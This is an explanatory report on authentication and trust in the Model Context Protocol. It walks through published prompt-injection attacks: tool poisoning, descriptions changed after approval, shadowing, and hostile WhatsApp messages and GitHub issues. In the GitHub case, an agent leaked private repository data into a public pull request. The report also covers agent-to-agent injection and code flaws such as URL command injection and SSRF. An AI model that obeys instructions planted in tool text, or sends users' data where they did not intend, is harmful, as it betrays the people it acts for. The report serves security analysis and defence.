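# Who must authenticate and validate when AI agents act on what servers send them

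## How an agent comes to act on what a server sends

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as looking up a record or sending a message, and ordinary software carries them out. To be useful, the agent needs connections to other programs. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that the AI company Anthropic published in November 2024, gives AI applications a common way to connect to tools and data. The US National Security Agency's guide to the protocol's security, *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), calls the protocol the de facto standard for communication among AI services. *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) reports that more than 21,000 MCP servers were open to the public internet by May 2026.

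An agent that uses MCP reads what servers send it and acts on it. So somebody has to establish who is at each end of the connection, and somebody has to decide how far to trust the data. People disagree about whether that work falls to the protocol's designers, the developers of the software at either end, the companies that make the models or the organisations that run the agents.

### The parts

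Three pieces of software take part, according to the architecture guide of the Model Context Protocol (2026). The host is the application, such as a chat app or a code editor, that runs the model and shows the user what it does. For each server it uses, the host creates a client, which holds the connection to that server. The server is the program that offers tools and data. A tool is a function the model can call, for instance to read a file or query a database.

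A server may be a program running on the user's own computer. Padilla points out that such a local server runs under the user's identity and can reach the user's files. A remote server responds over the network and usually handles many clients at once.

The model does not connect to servers directly. It produces text, and when that text is formatted as a tool call, the host intercepts it and passes it to the right client. The host also takes whatever a server returns and adds it to the context, which is all the text the model reads before deciding what to do next. Server-supplied context means any text or data from a server that the model reads or the client's code acts on.

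The designers of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) deliberately gave the host most of the security work. The specification's architecture page says that servers should be "extremely easy to build", while the host handles consent, enforces policy and combines the context from its clients. It also says that a server should not be able to read the whole conversation or see into other servers. This isolation protects one server's data from another, but it does not keep their texts apart once they arrive, because the host puts them all in front of the same model.

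### One request, followed through

Suppose a worker at a software company asks a chat app to summarise support ticket 4182 and send the summary to the billing team. The app uses two MCP servers, one for the company's tickets and one for its internal messages.

Before the worker types anything, each client has asked its server for a list of tools. The reply gives each tool's name, a tool description that explains to the model what the tool does and how to call it, and a schema, a machine-readable statement of the arguments the tool accepts. The ticket tool, for example, might accept a single whole number. The host merges both lists into one registry for the model. A server can later notify the client that its tools have changed, and the host then fetches the new list and updates the tools available to the model, even in the middle of a conversation.

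The worker's request now joins the tool descriptions in the context, and the model outputs a call to the ticket tool with the number 4182. The tools page of the Model Context Protocol specification describes tools as "model-controlled", which means that the model picks the tool and fills in the arguments. No programmer specified in advance that this request should lead to that call. The host may ask the worker to approve the call. The client then sends it to the ticket server, which looks up the record and returns the text.

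A customer wrote most of that text, perhaps in a form on the company's website. The ticket server stored it and now passes it on, and the host adds it to the same context as the worker's request. The model reads all this, writes a summary, and outputs another call, this time to the messaging server, with a recipient and the text to send. The messaging server receives a well-formed request from a client with valid credentials and sends the message. Because of the isolation rule, it receives neither the ticket nor the worker's request.

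| Data | Who wrote it | Who reads it | What can check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of tools, with descriptions and schemas | The developers of the two servers | The model, and the user if the host displays it | The host's code can confirm that a schema is well formed; it cannot vouch for a description |
| Request to summarise and send | The worker | The model | The host's own sign-in |
| Call for ticket 4182 | The model | The ticket server | The worker, if the host asks for approval; the server's checks on credentials, permissions and the number |
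| Text of the ticket | A customer | The model | The client can test format and length, but not purpose |
| Call to send the summary | The model, after reading everything above | The messaging server, then the billing team | The worker, if the host asks for approval; the server's checks on credentials and the address |
| Confirmation of sending | The messaging server | The model, which reports to the worker | The client can test the format |

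The worker's approval appears twice in the table, and it is conditional both times. Host developers rarely want to interrupt people at every step, so hosts need a way to tell harmless calls from risky ones. Servers can help by attaching labels to their tools. On the Model Context Protocol (2026) blog, the protocol's maintainers describe a host that approves a tool automatically when a trusted server has labelled it read-only, and asks for confirmation when the label marks it as destructive. Because the labels come from the server, the maintainers require clients to treat them as untrusted unless the server is trusted. The host or the user must decide which servers to trust.

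### What the older checks cover

Most of the checks in the table are familiar from the web. Authentication establishes who is making a request. Authorization determines what that party may do. Input validation checks whether the data has the form and range the program requires.

In a web shop, the checks on requests all run on the server. The shop's developer cannot know what software is at the other end of the connection, since anyone can send a request with any content in it. The server therefore asks for a password, checks whether the account may see the order and rejects an order for minus five chairs. In the other direction, browsers run code that websites send them, but inside a sandbox, which limits the files, networks and programs the code can reach. A person reads the text on the page and decides whether to believe it.

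MCP keeps the server's half of this pattern. For remote servers it relies on OAuth, the web standard that lets a user give one program access to another service without sharing a password. The user signs in, and an authorization server gives the client an access token, which lets whoever holds it use the service. The client attaches the token to each request. The authorization page of the Model Context Protocol (2025) specification requires the MCP server to confirm that it is the token's audience, meaning the service for which the authorization server issued the token, and to reject any other token. This whole procedure is optional and applies only to connections over HTTP, the web's standard protocol. A local server takes its credentials from its environment.

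The client has limited means of identifying the server. Each side reports its own name and version, but according to the Model Context Protocol's *Overview*, the protocol does not verify these details, and developers should not rely on them for security decisions. Encryption can tie a remote server to its web address, which stops an outsider from posing as the company's ticket system.

For ticket 4182, the token shows that the worker allowed this client to use the ticket server, and the encrypted connection shows that the text came from that server. Neither check verifies anything about the customer who wrote the text the model is about to read, so an honest, correctly authenticated server can still deliver a stranger's instructions.

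### Distrust in both directions

A trust boundary is a point where data passes from a less trusted part of a system to a more trusted one and should be checked. The web shop's most important boundary is where its server receives requests. In the ticket example, data crosses a trust boundary each time server text enters the context and each time a call reaches a server.

The host's problem is that the model treats server text as grounds for action. Padilla describes an agent as reading tool descriptions and stored documents "as *trusted context*" before it generates the arguments for its next call, and traces several kinds of vulnerability to this link between prose and code execution. A prompt injection is text from an outside source that the model follows as if it were an instruction from its user. It can be in a tool description, which the server's developer controls, or in a result such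 as the ticket, which almost anybody might have written. Developers of hosts and clients therefore have to distrust all servers, even those whose operators mean no harm.

The server, by contrast, receives arguments that a model chose, and other people's text may have influenced the choice. Developers of web servers have long allowed for malicious users and forged requests. Here the user may be honest, the client free of bugs and the token valid, yet the user may never have wanted the call. The messaging server cannot detect this from the request. It can limit the damage by enforcing the worker's permissions, checking the recipient's address and restricting how many messages one caller may send. It can also be designed not to treat a valid token as proof that the worker wanted the call.

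*Systematization of Knowledge* (Gaire, Gyawali and colleagues, 2025), a survey of MCP security, traces both difficulties to control flow, the order in which a program does things. A programmer who connects two ordinary web services fixes that order in advance, but with MCP the model works it out from the context as it goes. Anyone who can write into the context therefore has some chance of affecting which call comes next.

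The NSA's May 2026 guide describes the change more dramatically, saying that "the protocol reverses a familiar interaction pattern" in which clients request data from servers, because MCP servers are often expected to query and sometimes carry out actions for the clients connected to them. This description is awkward because web servers have long carried out actions for their clients, such as selling train tickets, and in MCP the client still sends the request and the server still answers. The difference is where the decision behind the request comes from. The NSA's description covers servers acting on behalf of clients but omits the client's model acting on what servers send. The guide addresses this elsewhere, advising organisations to treat every output from a tool or model as untrusted input to the next stage, even when the component that produced it has already passed review.

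The Model Context Protocol specification's tools page sets stricter rules for servers than for clients. Servers MUST validate all tool inputs, apply access controls, limit the rate of calls and sanitize their outputs. Clients SHOULD validate results before passing them to the model, and SHOULD show the user a tool's inputs before calling the server. In internet standards, MUST marks an absolute requirement and SHOULD marks a recommendation that a developer may set aside for good reason. Much the same would be true on the web, where servers would also face the stricter rules, but here clients face a newer danger because they receive text that a model will act on.

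### What a schema can and cannot check

Validation in MCP mostly means comparing data with a schema. The specification's example describes a person whose name must be text and whose age must be a whole number no lower than zero. Software can apply such rules quickly and get the same answer every time. A schema for the ticket tool could reject "banana" as a ticket number, and one for the messaging tool could reject a recipient that is not formatted as an address.

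Even here the check is narrow. Ticket 4183 is as valid a number as ticket 4182, so if it belongs to a department whose records the worker isn't allowed to see, only an authorization check will catch the error. The same goes for a correctly formed address that belongs to the wrong person.

The schema can check almost nothing about the body of the ticket. It can require a string and cap its length, but any English sentence within that limit passes. Suppose the customer wrote, "Please forward this to your finance department." To the support worker, this is information about what the customer wants. If the worker had typed the same words into the chat app, they would be an instruction. The difference lies in who wrote the words and what the worker meant the agent to do, and the string contains neither.

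Web developers faced a similar problem with databases, where an attacker could slip commands into a form field. They reliably prevent this by sending the command and the field's contents separately, so that the database treats the contents only as a value. This works because database languages have a fixed grammar that defines what counts as a command. A language model, however, takes in the user's request, the tool descriptions and the ticket as one body of text, and any of it can affect the output. Conventional network defences have the same limit. Gaire and colleagues observe that firewalls cannot inspect the intent behind an MCP message, even when they can read every field in it.

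A tool can have an output schema as well as an input schema. The developer of the ticket server could reduce the problem by using an output schema to return only a status, a date and an amount, which would leave little room for sentences. But the worker wanted a summary of what the customer wrote, so the server has to return the customer's own words. Another model could estimate whether a passage looks like an instruction, but its estimate can be wrong, so this is less reliable than checking that a value is a whole number.

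### Before MCP

Long before language models, programs caused harm because they had too much authority and didn't track whose request they were using it for. Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes an accident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. A compiler, which translates source code into a form a machine can run, had permission to write to a system directory because it kept usage statistics there. Users could also name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. One user gave the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system allowed the write, which destroyed the billing records.

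Hardy found it surprisingly hard to decide who was to blame. The code that wrote the debugging output was correct when it was written. A check for the system directory might have blocked legitimate requests, and a check for the billing file would have missed the other sensitive files in that directory. In Hardy's view, the underlying fault was that the compiler had authority from both its own permission and its user, and had no way to specify which it was using at a given moment. A program is now called a confused deputy if someone who lacks authority leads it to use its own authority for them.

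Hardy's remedy was the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and carries permission to use it, so that the compiler would write the user's output using only the user's permission. MCP mostly separates identification from permission. A server may return an identifier, called a state handle, so that work can continue across several calls. Under the official guidance, a server that authenticates its callers should treat the handle as only a name and check the caller's authorization again on each call.

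The agent in the ticket example fits Hardy's description well, because it has the worker's permission to send messages and reads text from a customer who doesn't have that permission. Servers can be deputies too. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* (2025) uses the term for MCP servers that connect onward to other services. The agent is more vulnerable than the compiler in one respect. The user at Tymshare could supply only a file name, because the compiler's code fixed what it would do with that name, but text that reaches a language model can change what the program does next.

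Until 2023, researchers had generally assumed that anyone attacking a model would be typing into it. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) showed that an attacker could plant instructions in material the model was likely to retrieve, such as a web page or an email, and so reach other people's systems without direct access. They called this indirect prompt injection and demonstrated it against Bing's GPT-4 chat, code-completion tools and test applications of their own. They compared it to running arbitrary code, because the line between data and instructions blurs once an application retrieves untrusted text for a model.

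According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI debuts new plugin feature for ChatGPT* (2023), OpenAI introduced plugins on March 23, 2023, to let outside developers give ChatGPT new data and abilities. They were available at first to a small group of users. By May, the security researcher Johann Rehberger had shown that a web page could make plugins leak a user's email, as Willison described in *Let ChatGPT visit a website and have your email stolen*.

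In the history that Gaire and colleagues give, programmers first wrote a separate connector for every pairing of model and data source. Plugins came next, but they tied developers to a single vendor. MCP followed, and lets any model work with any server. This is convenient, but it also removed a party that might have taken charge. With plugins, OpenAI made the model, ran the application and decided which plugins to admit. With MCP, four unrelated organisations may supply the model, the host and the two servers, and the text may come from a customer whom none of them has met.

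The overview of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification states that users must understand and consent to all data access and operations, and that hosts must obtain explicit consent before invoking any tool. Those two "musts" are in lower case, however, and under the document's own convention only capitalised key words have the force of a requirement. The capitalised guidance is that implementors SHOULD take steps such as building consent into their applications and following good security practice. The specification is restrained because MCP governs the messages between client and server, and leaves each application free to decide how it uses its model and what it does with the context. Those messages don't determine what the worker sees on screen or how the model interprets the customer's words. The maintainers accordingly acknowledge that MCP "cannot enforce these security principles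 at the protocol level".

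## Attacks through text that the model reads

Since April 2025, security researchers have published attacks in which text from a server makes an agent do something harmful. The attacker doesn't need to steal a password or break into the host. The hostile text can be in a tool description, either from the start or after a change that the user never approved, and one server's description can alter how the agent uses another server's tools. The text can also be in a message, web page or bug report that a stranger wrote and an honest server passed on.

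Nearly all the evidence comes from demonstrations on accounts and machines that researchers set up for the purpose. A demonstration proves that an attack can work against a particular product at a particular time, but gives little evidence of how many people the attack has harmed. Several of the researchers work for companies that sell protection against such attacks, and their articles advertise it.

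### Hostile tool descriptions

Tool poisoning is prompt injection placed in a tool's description or in other information about the tool. The term comes from *MCP Security Notification* (2025) by Invariant Labs, a company that develops security software for agents. Its researchers built an MCP server with a working tool for adding two numbers. The tool's description also contained instructions to read private files on the user's computer and hand over their contents. The researchers connected this server to Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. When the agent used the tool, it read a configuration file of the kind that often holds credentials for other MCP servers, along with a private key for logging in to other machines. It sent both to the server as part of the call.

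The agent trusted text from the server's developer and could open files with the user's authority. Many hosts showed users only a simplified version of a tool description, so nobody reviewed the text that the model read. Cursor asked the user to approve the call, but the approval box left out most of what the agent was about to send, including the key. Checking the call against a schema could not stop the theft, because the stolen data was sent in a text field and a private key is valid text.

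Three weeks later, *How MCP servers can steal your conversation history* (2025), by the security company Trail of Bits, described a similar attack on a different target. A poisoned description could make a model send the attacker everything the user had typed so far. The description could also have no visible effect until a certain kind of data, such as a customer's financial details, came up in the conversation, so someone who tried the tool for an afternoon before approving it would probably notice nothing wrong.

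Invariant Labs argued that MCP places too much trust in tool descriptions, and called for changes to the protocol, servers and clients. But the model has to read the descriptions to choose between tools, and legitimate descriptions contain many instructions, such as to look up a customer's number before requesting an invoice. A host therefore can't reject a description just because it tells the model to do something.

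### Descriptions that change after approval

Users often approve a server only once, when they install it. A malicious server can send a harmless tool description at first and a hostile one later. Security researchers often call this a "rug pull". Invariant Labs compared it to a known problem with the Python Package Index, a public library of software, where someone can upload a harmless package and add malicious code in a later version. The attack is even easier with a remote MCP server, because the user doesn't have to install an update. The server can send different text the next time the client asks for its list of tools.

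Here the user approved the server developer's description, but the description has since changed. The agent still has all the authority the user originally gave it, and nothing compares the new description with the approved one. Invariant Labs found that some clients displayed a description at installation but did not tell the user when it changed, and it recommended pinning as a remedy.

Honest developers also change their tools. The NSA notes that an MCP server may make continual small improvements in the background, and that users often don't learn of changes, whether honest or malicious. As a result, a service that was harmless when the user approved it could later gain access to sensitive resources without triggering a review. An attacker can use the protocol's notification of changed tools just as an honest developer can, even mid-conversation.

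### One server's text and another server's tools

MCP's isolation rule does not separate the servers' texts once they reach the model, and an attacker can exploit this. In a second test with Cursor, Invariant Labs connected a trusted server that could send email and a hostile one that offered to add numbers. The hostile server's description included false information about the email tool. The agent then sent the user's emails to the attacker, even when the user had named a different recipient. Its replies didn't mention the changed recipient, which was visible only in the arguments of the call.

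Invariant Labs calls this shadowing. The attack works through the hostile tool's description, so the agent never has to run the tool. The agent treated one server's text as documentation for a second, trusted server, and used the permission to send email that the user had given the trusted server. No check confined each description to its own tool. This is the confused deputy again, with the agent in the compiler's position. Willison makes the same connection and attributes the weakness to language models trusting anyone who can send them convincing text.

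A week after the first disclosure, Invariant Labs' *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025) combined shadowing with a change after approval. The researchers connected an agent to a trusted WhatsApp server and to their own server, which offered a random fact of the day. The fact tool's description was harmless when the user approved it, but the second time the server started, it supplied a new one that changed how the agent sent WhatsApp messages. When the user sent a message, it went to the attacker's number, along with any chat history already in the agent's context.

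WhatsApp's encryption did not prevent the theft, because it protects a message on its way to the recipient, and here the attacker was the recipient. Invariant Labs points out that sandboxing the hostile server would not have helped either, because that server only had to supply text. The agent never called the hostile server during the theft, and the hostile server never communicated with the WhatsApp server.

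According to Invariant Labs, the user had one chance to stop the attack, because both Cursor and Claude Desktop, Anthropic's chat app, required the user to confirm each call. The NSA's summary of the case therefore exaggerates slightly when it says that the data left without the user's notice or approval. But the confirmation box showed an unfamiliar phone number, which few people would check against their contacts, and only the harmless beginning of the message, so the user approved the call without seeing what it would do.

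### An honest server and a stranger's text

Two days after publishing the WhatsApp demonstration, Invariant Labs added a version that needed no hostile server. The attacker only had to know the user's phone number and send a WhatsApp message. When the agent listed the user's recent chats, it read the attacker's message and then leaked the user's contacts. The trusted WhatsApp server had worked correctly, returning the messages that people had sent.

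Invariant Labs found this version harder to carry out, and the text from the first test did not work without changes. The researchers suggested that developers may train models to give tool results less weight than tool descriptions, and that results appear less prominently in the context. They did not test either explanation. A stranger's message may be less likely to succeed than a hostile description, but far more people can send one, because an attacker who uses a description must first persuade the user to install a server.

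The best-known case of this kind involves GitHub, where programmers store and share code in repositories. Anyone can file an issue, such as a bug report, on a public repository. In *GitHub MCP Exploited* (May 2025), Invariant Labs set up a user with one public repository and several private ones, connected Claude Desktop to GitHub's official MCP server, and filed a hostile issue on the public repository. When the user asked the agent to look at the open issues, the agent, which ran Claude 4 Opus, read the hostile one, fetched information from the private repositories and published it in a pull request, a proposed code change that anyone could read. It included the names of private projects, the user's salary and a plan to move to South America.

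The agent had acted on a stranger's text with the permissions of the user's GitHub account, which could read the private repositories and write to the public one. Claude Desktop asks users to confirm each call by default, but Invariant Labs observed that many users choose to allow all calls and stop watching them.

Each step in the GitHub case was also something the user might reasonably want. Agents need to read issues to be useful to programmers, who often ask them to read private code and open pull requests too. The harm came from the order of the calls, which carried private information to a public place, and no part of the system checked for that. Invariant Labs calls such a sequence a toxic agent flow. In *GitHub MCP Exploited*, Willison describes the same danger as a "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to malicious instructions and a way to send information out. GitHub's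 server supplied all three, so the attack did not require the user to connect a second server.

Invariant Labs and the NSA differ on what went wrong. Invariant Labs says that GitHub's server code has no flaw and that GitHub can't solve the problem alone by patching it. The NSA blames the blanket access that users grant to the server, which can cover every repository they own, and describes malicious or compromised tools reading private content. In the original demonstration, however, the tools worked as intended. The NSA's point about access is sound, and Invariant Labs also recommends limiting an agent to the repositories it needs. It proposes allowing an agent only one repository per session, a rule its own product can enforce. This rule would have stopped the leak, but it would also block legitimate tasks that involve two repositories.

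In August 2025, GitHub announced a narrower measure: its MCP server would scan tool calls involving public repositories for passwords, keys and other secrets (GitHub, 2025). GitHub acknowledged that public content can contain instructions that trick agents into giving away credentials. The scan blocks a common way to steal keys, but it probably would not have caught the salary and emigration plan that Invariant Labs extracted, because they look like ordinary writing.

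WebMCP, a way for a website to offer tools directly to a visitor's agent, could spread the same weakness to many more websites. In *The WebMCP Tools You Expose To Agents*, Manic (2026) warns site owners that the main danger comes from user comments on honest sites, not from malicious sites, because an agent can't tell instructions in a comment from the owner's. A shop that lets agents read its product reviews would, like GitHub's server, pass on text that it didn't write and couldn't guarantee was safe.

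### A malicious server with real users

The clearest case of an attack on real users is postmark-mcp, a server that let agents send email through the commercial service Postmark. The security company Koi disclosed it in September 2025 as the first malicious MCP server found in real use. Its author had copied the code from a genuine Postmark project and published it under the same name on npm, a public registry of software packages, where developers downloaded it. Version 1.0.16 added a single line of code that sent a hidden copy of every email to an address the author controlled. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in a public database of malicious packages, confirms that the malicious behavior began with this version.

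Users of postmark-mcp trusted the package's author, and the server had authority to send email on their behalf. They had no check on who had published the package or on what the new version did. In this respect the case resembles a change after approval, but the change was in the server's code and the model never read anything hostile. Koi obscures this difference when it suggests that an AI assistant will copy emails to a random address if a tool says so. Koi says elsewhere that the assistant could not detect the hidden copy. A model that resisted every prompt injection would still have sent the emails, and a client that compared tool descriptions would have found no changed text.

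Koi's explanation of why people trusted the package is also open to doubt. Koi says the tool had worked flawlessly for 15 versions, and warns of tools that are legitimate for months before they become malicious. But ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025), a notice from Thailand's computer emergency response team, dates the first upload to September 15 and the malicious version to September 17. If those dates are right, the package had two days to earn trust, and its use of Postmark's name probably mattered more than its record. Postmark told The Stack, a technology news site, that it had no connection to the package and had not yet published its own server on npm.

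Nobody has established how much email the author collected. Koi started from 1,500 downloads a week and assumed that a fifth were in active use, each at a different organisation. It then assumed that each of these 300 organisations sent 10 to 50 emails a day. That gives 3,000 to 15,000 stolen emails daily, which Koi calls a guess. Koi identifies no affected organisation. The author deleted the package from npm after Koi made contact, but this did not remove copies already installed.

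Attempts to plant hostile text for a model to read have also become more common outside the laboratory, although the evidence is less specific. SmarterArticles' *Your AI Agent Will Be Compromised* (2026) cites a July 2026 report by the security company Check Point, which recorded a roughly fivefold rise in detections of indirect prompt injection between March and May. By May, these detections made up nearly one per cent of all the prompts Check Point observed. A detection means only that a filter found suspicious text, so these figures don't show how many attacks succeeded.

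### From one agent to the next

Organisations increasingly connect agents to each other, which lets hostile text pass from one agent to another. Suppose the billing team in the ticket example has its own agent, which reads incoming messages and can issue refunds. The support worker's agent sends it a summary of ticket 4182. If the customer's words have influenced that summary, they now reach the billing agent in a message from a colleague's account. The customer could not write to the billing agent directly, and the support worker's agent could not issue refunds, but the connection between the two agents lets the customer's text reach one that can.

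The NSA describes the underlying problem as implicit trust, where one agent accepts another's output without verifying it. The receiving agent may treat as an instruction what the first agent produced as a plain result. The NSA therefore considers it a systemic risk, rather than a fault in any one agent, when hostile text spreads through a chain of agents.

In August 2026, researchers at Pillar Security disclosed a vulnerability in a repository that Google used every day. *I'll Just Call You* (Lisichkin, 2026) reports that an attacker could turn one agent against another in this public repository, which holds Google's Agent Development Kit for building agents in Python. According to Cyber Security News, one agent had few privileges and responded whenever a member of the public opened an issue or pull request. Another agent had real authority over the code and was reserved for the project's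 trusted maintainers. An outsider could use prompt injection to make the public-facing agent call the privileged one.

In an abstract for the security conference DEF CON 34, Lisichkin recalls that the flaw seemed trivial at first because an outsider could apparently only make the public-facing agent post a comment of the outsider's choosing. The comment was dangerous because the second agent accepted a request from the first without establishing who was behind it. OECD's *AI Agent-to-Agent Attack Exposes Security Flaws in Google's ADK for Python* (2026), an entry in a public database of AI incidents, reports that attackers could have reached sensitive credentials and tampered with pull requests. Google deleted the vulnerable workflows and patched the flaws after the researchers demonstrated the attack.

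An independent researcher, Syed Anas Mohiuddin, disclosed similar chains that directly involve MCP. Antipov's *ИИ-агенты научились заражать друг друга командами через доверительные связи MCP* (2026) explains that a component may check requests from a trusted internal agent less strictly than requests from outside. An attacker can enter through the protocol agents use to talk to each other and end up using whatever an MCP server can reach, while every component works normally. *Le Model Context Protocol (MCP), utilisé pour les communications entre agents IA*, on the French site Developpez.com, adds that the MCP servers hold each agent's credentials and that agents trust other internal agents by default. One of the flaws Mohiuddin found was in Google's MCP Toolbox, and Google fixed it in version 1.5.0.

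More agents also give an attacker more routes. Nandy (2026), in *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, lists 14 and tests them all on a system of six agents. Defences at the edge of the system can't inspect the messages that agents exchange inside it. Agents that share tools can end up using each other's privileges. A compromised agent can also influence the agent that assigns its work, so protecting the top agent from the public isn't enough.

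### What authentication proves

*MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times* (Dhamsania, 2026) traces the rules through five stages in the official changelog since 2024. Stricter rules make it harder for an outsider to pose as a user or misuse a token, but they would have done little against most of the attacks above, because the parties in those attacks were who they appeared to be.

| Case | What perfect authentication would have confirmed | What would still have gone unchecked |
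|---|---|---|
| WhatsApp, with a hostile server | The new description came from the server that the user had installed | Whether the description was honest about another server's tool |
| WhatsApp, with a hostile message | The list of chats came from the trusted WhatsApp server | Whether a message in the list was safe for the agent to act on |
| GitHub | The user had authorised the agent, and the issue came from GitHub | Whether the user wanted what the issue's author wanted |
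| Google's Agent Development Kit | The request came from the project's own agent | Whether an outsider had caused that agent to make it |

As with ticket 4182, authentication identifies who sent a message, but whether it is safe to act on the message depends on the sender's intentions and on where the sender got the text.

The same limit applies to digital signatures, which prove who sent a piece of data and that nobody has altered it since. The NSA recommends adding them to MCP messages, where they would reveal whether an attacker had tampered with a description on its way to the client. They would not have caught the hostile description in the WhatsApp demonstration, because it arrived exactly as its author had written it.

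Knowing a tool's origin helps when the attacker lies about it. Anyone who had asked Postmark about postmark-mcp would have learned that the company had not released it. The NSA also describes MCP software that looks up tools by name, sometimes in public registries, and can load an attacker's tool because it has the same name as a trusted one. Clients often cannot specify exactly which tool they mean, and a reliable identifier would fix this. But verifying an author's identity does not always expose an attacker. Koi reports that the author of postmark-mcp was a software engineer who used his real name and had a public record of legitimate projects, so a check on his identity would have revealed nothing alarming.

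For text that passes through several hands, the more useful information is its provenance, a record of where each part originally came from. Nandy found that signed messages and provenance tracking together cut successful injections between agents by 91 per cent. The result covers both measures, so it doesn't show how much the signatures contributed. In the billing example, a signature would prove that the summary came from the support worker's agent. A provenance record could also show that the summary drew on a customer's ticket, which would give the billing agent's software a reason to refuse a refund until a person had looked at it. But a model that writes a summary mixes its sources, and software can't easily work out which sources each sentence drew on. The cautious solution is to mark the whole summary as untrusted, but then nearly everything an agent writes after reading a stranger's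 text needs the same mark.

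## Attacks through data and credentials that ordinary code handles

The author of postmark-mcp deliberately added the code that stole email, but honest developers leave security gaps by accident in the code around the model. That code takes addresses, arguments and credentials from the other end of a connection and acts on them directly, so an attacker who finds a gap doesn't have to deceive a model.

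These flaws are easier to repair than prompt injection, which no language model is known to resist in every case. Code follows fixed rules, so a developer who finds a missing check can add it and test it. Such a flaw usually receives a number in CVE, a public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, and the developer releases a corrected version.

### Sign-in data from a malicious server

Remote MCP servers often require the user to sign in. The client requests the sign-in web address from the server and opens it in the user's browser. The client's code therefore acts on data from the server before the model reads any of the server's tool descriptions.

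In July 2025, the security company JFrog disclosed a flaw in how mcp-remote, a popular program, handled that address. Many hosts could connect only to local servers, so mcp-remote ran on the user's computer and connected them to remote ones. JFrog's *Critical RCE Vulnerability in mcp-remote* (2025) explains that a malicious server could reply with an address that made the user's computer run the attacker's commands. On Windows the attacker could run any command, while on macOS and Linux they could start programs but had less control over them. The flaw, CVE-2025-6514, affected versions 0.0.5 to 0.1.15 and was fixed in 0.1.16. JFrog rated its severity at 9.6 out of 10.

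To open the address, mcp-remote passed it to a helper package, which on Windows put it inside a command for PowerShell, a command-line program. PowerShell could then treat part of the address as a command. The solution is to keep the address separate from the command, just as web developers keep data separate from database commands to prevent the same problem.

The client should have made the missing check, because the attacker controlled the server. The developer of mcp-remote could have rejected any address that did not point to a web page, and the developers of the helper could have kept the address separate from the command. The official MCP library for TypeScript, which mcp-remote used for the sign-in, processed the address first but required only a valid URL, which can point to a file or program as well as a web page.

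JFrog calls this the first case of full remote code execution in a real-world scenario on a machine that had connected to an untrusted MCP server. The scenario was realistic, but JFrog staged the attack and reports no victims. It advised users to update, or else to connect only to trusted servers over encrypted connections. Without encryption, an attacker on the same local network could intercept a connection to a trusted server and substitute a malicious reply.

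Fifteen months later, Pillar Security disclosed almost the same flaw in OpenCode, a widely used coding agent. The Hacker News' *OpenCode Flaw Lets Malicious MCP Servers Execute Code During Sign-In* (2026) traces it to a package called open, which mcp-remote had also used. Someone had reported the package's Windows behaviour as a risk in 2023, and its maintainers fixed it in version 11, but OpenCode still used an older version. OpenCode versions 1.0.137 to 1.18.32 were vulnerable on Windows and the Windows Subsystem for Linux, and the attacker's code would have run with the developer's access.

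Pillar proposed a severity of 9.8 for the OpenCode flaw, which looks slightly too high. JFrog's lower score for mcp-remote takes into account that the attack requires a user to act. The OpenCode attack did too, because adding the hostile server had no effect until the developer started the sign-in.

The usual defence is to check that an address begins with "http" or "https". OpenCode's developers added this check in version 1.18.33, but the check alone would not have made an address safe to put in a command, because an ordinary-looking https address could carry the attack. In *Researchers Warn OpenCode Quietly Patched Critical RCE Flaw*, Poireault (2026) reports that the crucial change was the update to the helper package.

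Anomaly, the company behind OpenCode, released that version on September 28, 2026, but did not request a CVE number or publish a warning. Its security policy places MCP servers that a user has configured "outside our trust boundary", and the company told Pillar that malicious servers fell outside its threat model, the set of attacks it tries to prevent. Poireault reports that Pillar is concerned that, without a CVE number, the scanners companies use to find vulnerable software will not flag the old versions. An organisation whose programmers use OpenCode therefore has to check the version numbers itself.

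Anomaly's position is reasonable for local servers, which can already do most of what the user can, although people dispute how clients should launch them. A remote server doesn't have that access, and someone who adds one agrees to use its tools, not to let its operator run programs on their computer. The user's judgement may also become outdated. The Hacker News points out that an attacker could take over an honest server or acquire its web address after the user has added it.

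### Addresses that an agent supplies to a server

Arguments from an agent can also be dangerous when a server's code acts on them. Suppose the company's ticket server can fetch attachments from the web. It runs inside the company's network, where it can reach a payroll system that outsiders can't. If a caller can make the ticket server fetch an "attachment" from the payroll system's address, the caller may receive payroll data without connecting to that system.

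In server-side request forgery (SSRF), an attacker makes a server send a request to an address the attacker chose. This is another case of the confused deputy, because the attacker exploits the server's position on the network, which the attacker lacks. *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the MCP version, in which the server builds a request from all or part of an address supplied by an agent, without checking where the address really leads.

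The flaw that Mohiuddin found in Google's MCP Toolbox for Databases was of this kind. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-14540 Detail* (2026), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, the toolbox component that makes web requests cleaned up the values that callers supplied. But it followed all redirects, which are replies that send a program to a different address, and it did not check the IP address that each request was about to reach. A request could therefore start at a permitted site and end at an internal machine.

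Stricter checks on the agent's argument might not have caught this, because the argument could look harmless while the dangerous address appeared only in the reply. The flaw affected versions 0.3.0 to 1.4.0. According to Stanciuc, Google's fix added lists of allowed and blocked address ranges and a guard against DNS rebinding, in which a domain name leads to a harmless address when a program checks it and to an internal one when the program connects. The server has to check the address it actually connects to, every time it connects.

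Google rated the vulnerability's severity at 8.0 out of 10. The CVE record, MITRE's *Server-Side Request Forgery via Unrestricted HTTP Redirection in MCP Toolbox* (2026), listed no known exploitation at the end of July 2026.

An SSRF attack can involve a deceived model but doesn't require one. According to the NVD entry, the harmful value can come from an attacker or from a malicious prompt that influences an agent. The toolbox received the same value either way, so Google's developers could block both routes with the same code. A client's developers could not have done this reliably, because they don't know which addresses are internal to someone else's network, and a redirect happens after the request has left the client. Mohiuddin says JPMorgan Chase, the software company Weaviate and two government bodies have fixed the same type of flaw.

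### One identity for many clients

Many MCP servers are intermediaries. For example, a company might offer an MCP server that lets agents work with files in another company's storage service. The client signs in to the MCP server, which gets its own permission from the storage service. The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* explains that the MCP server can become a confused deputy when it uses a single identity with the storage service for all its users and lets any new client register automatically.

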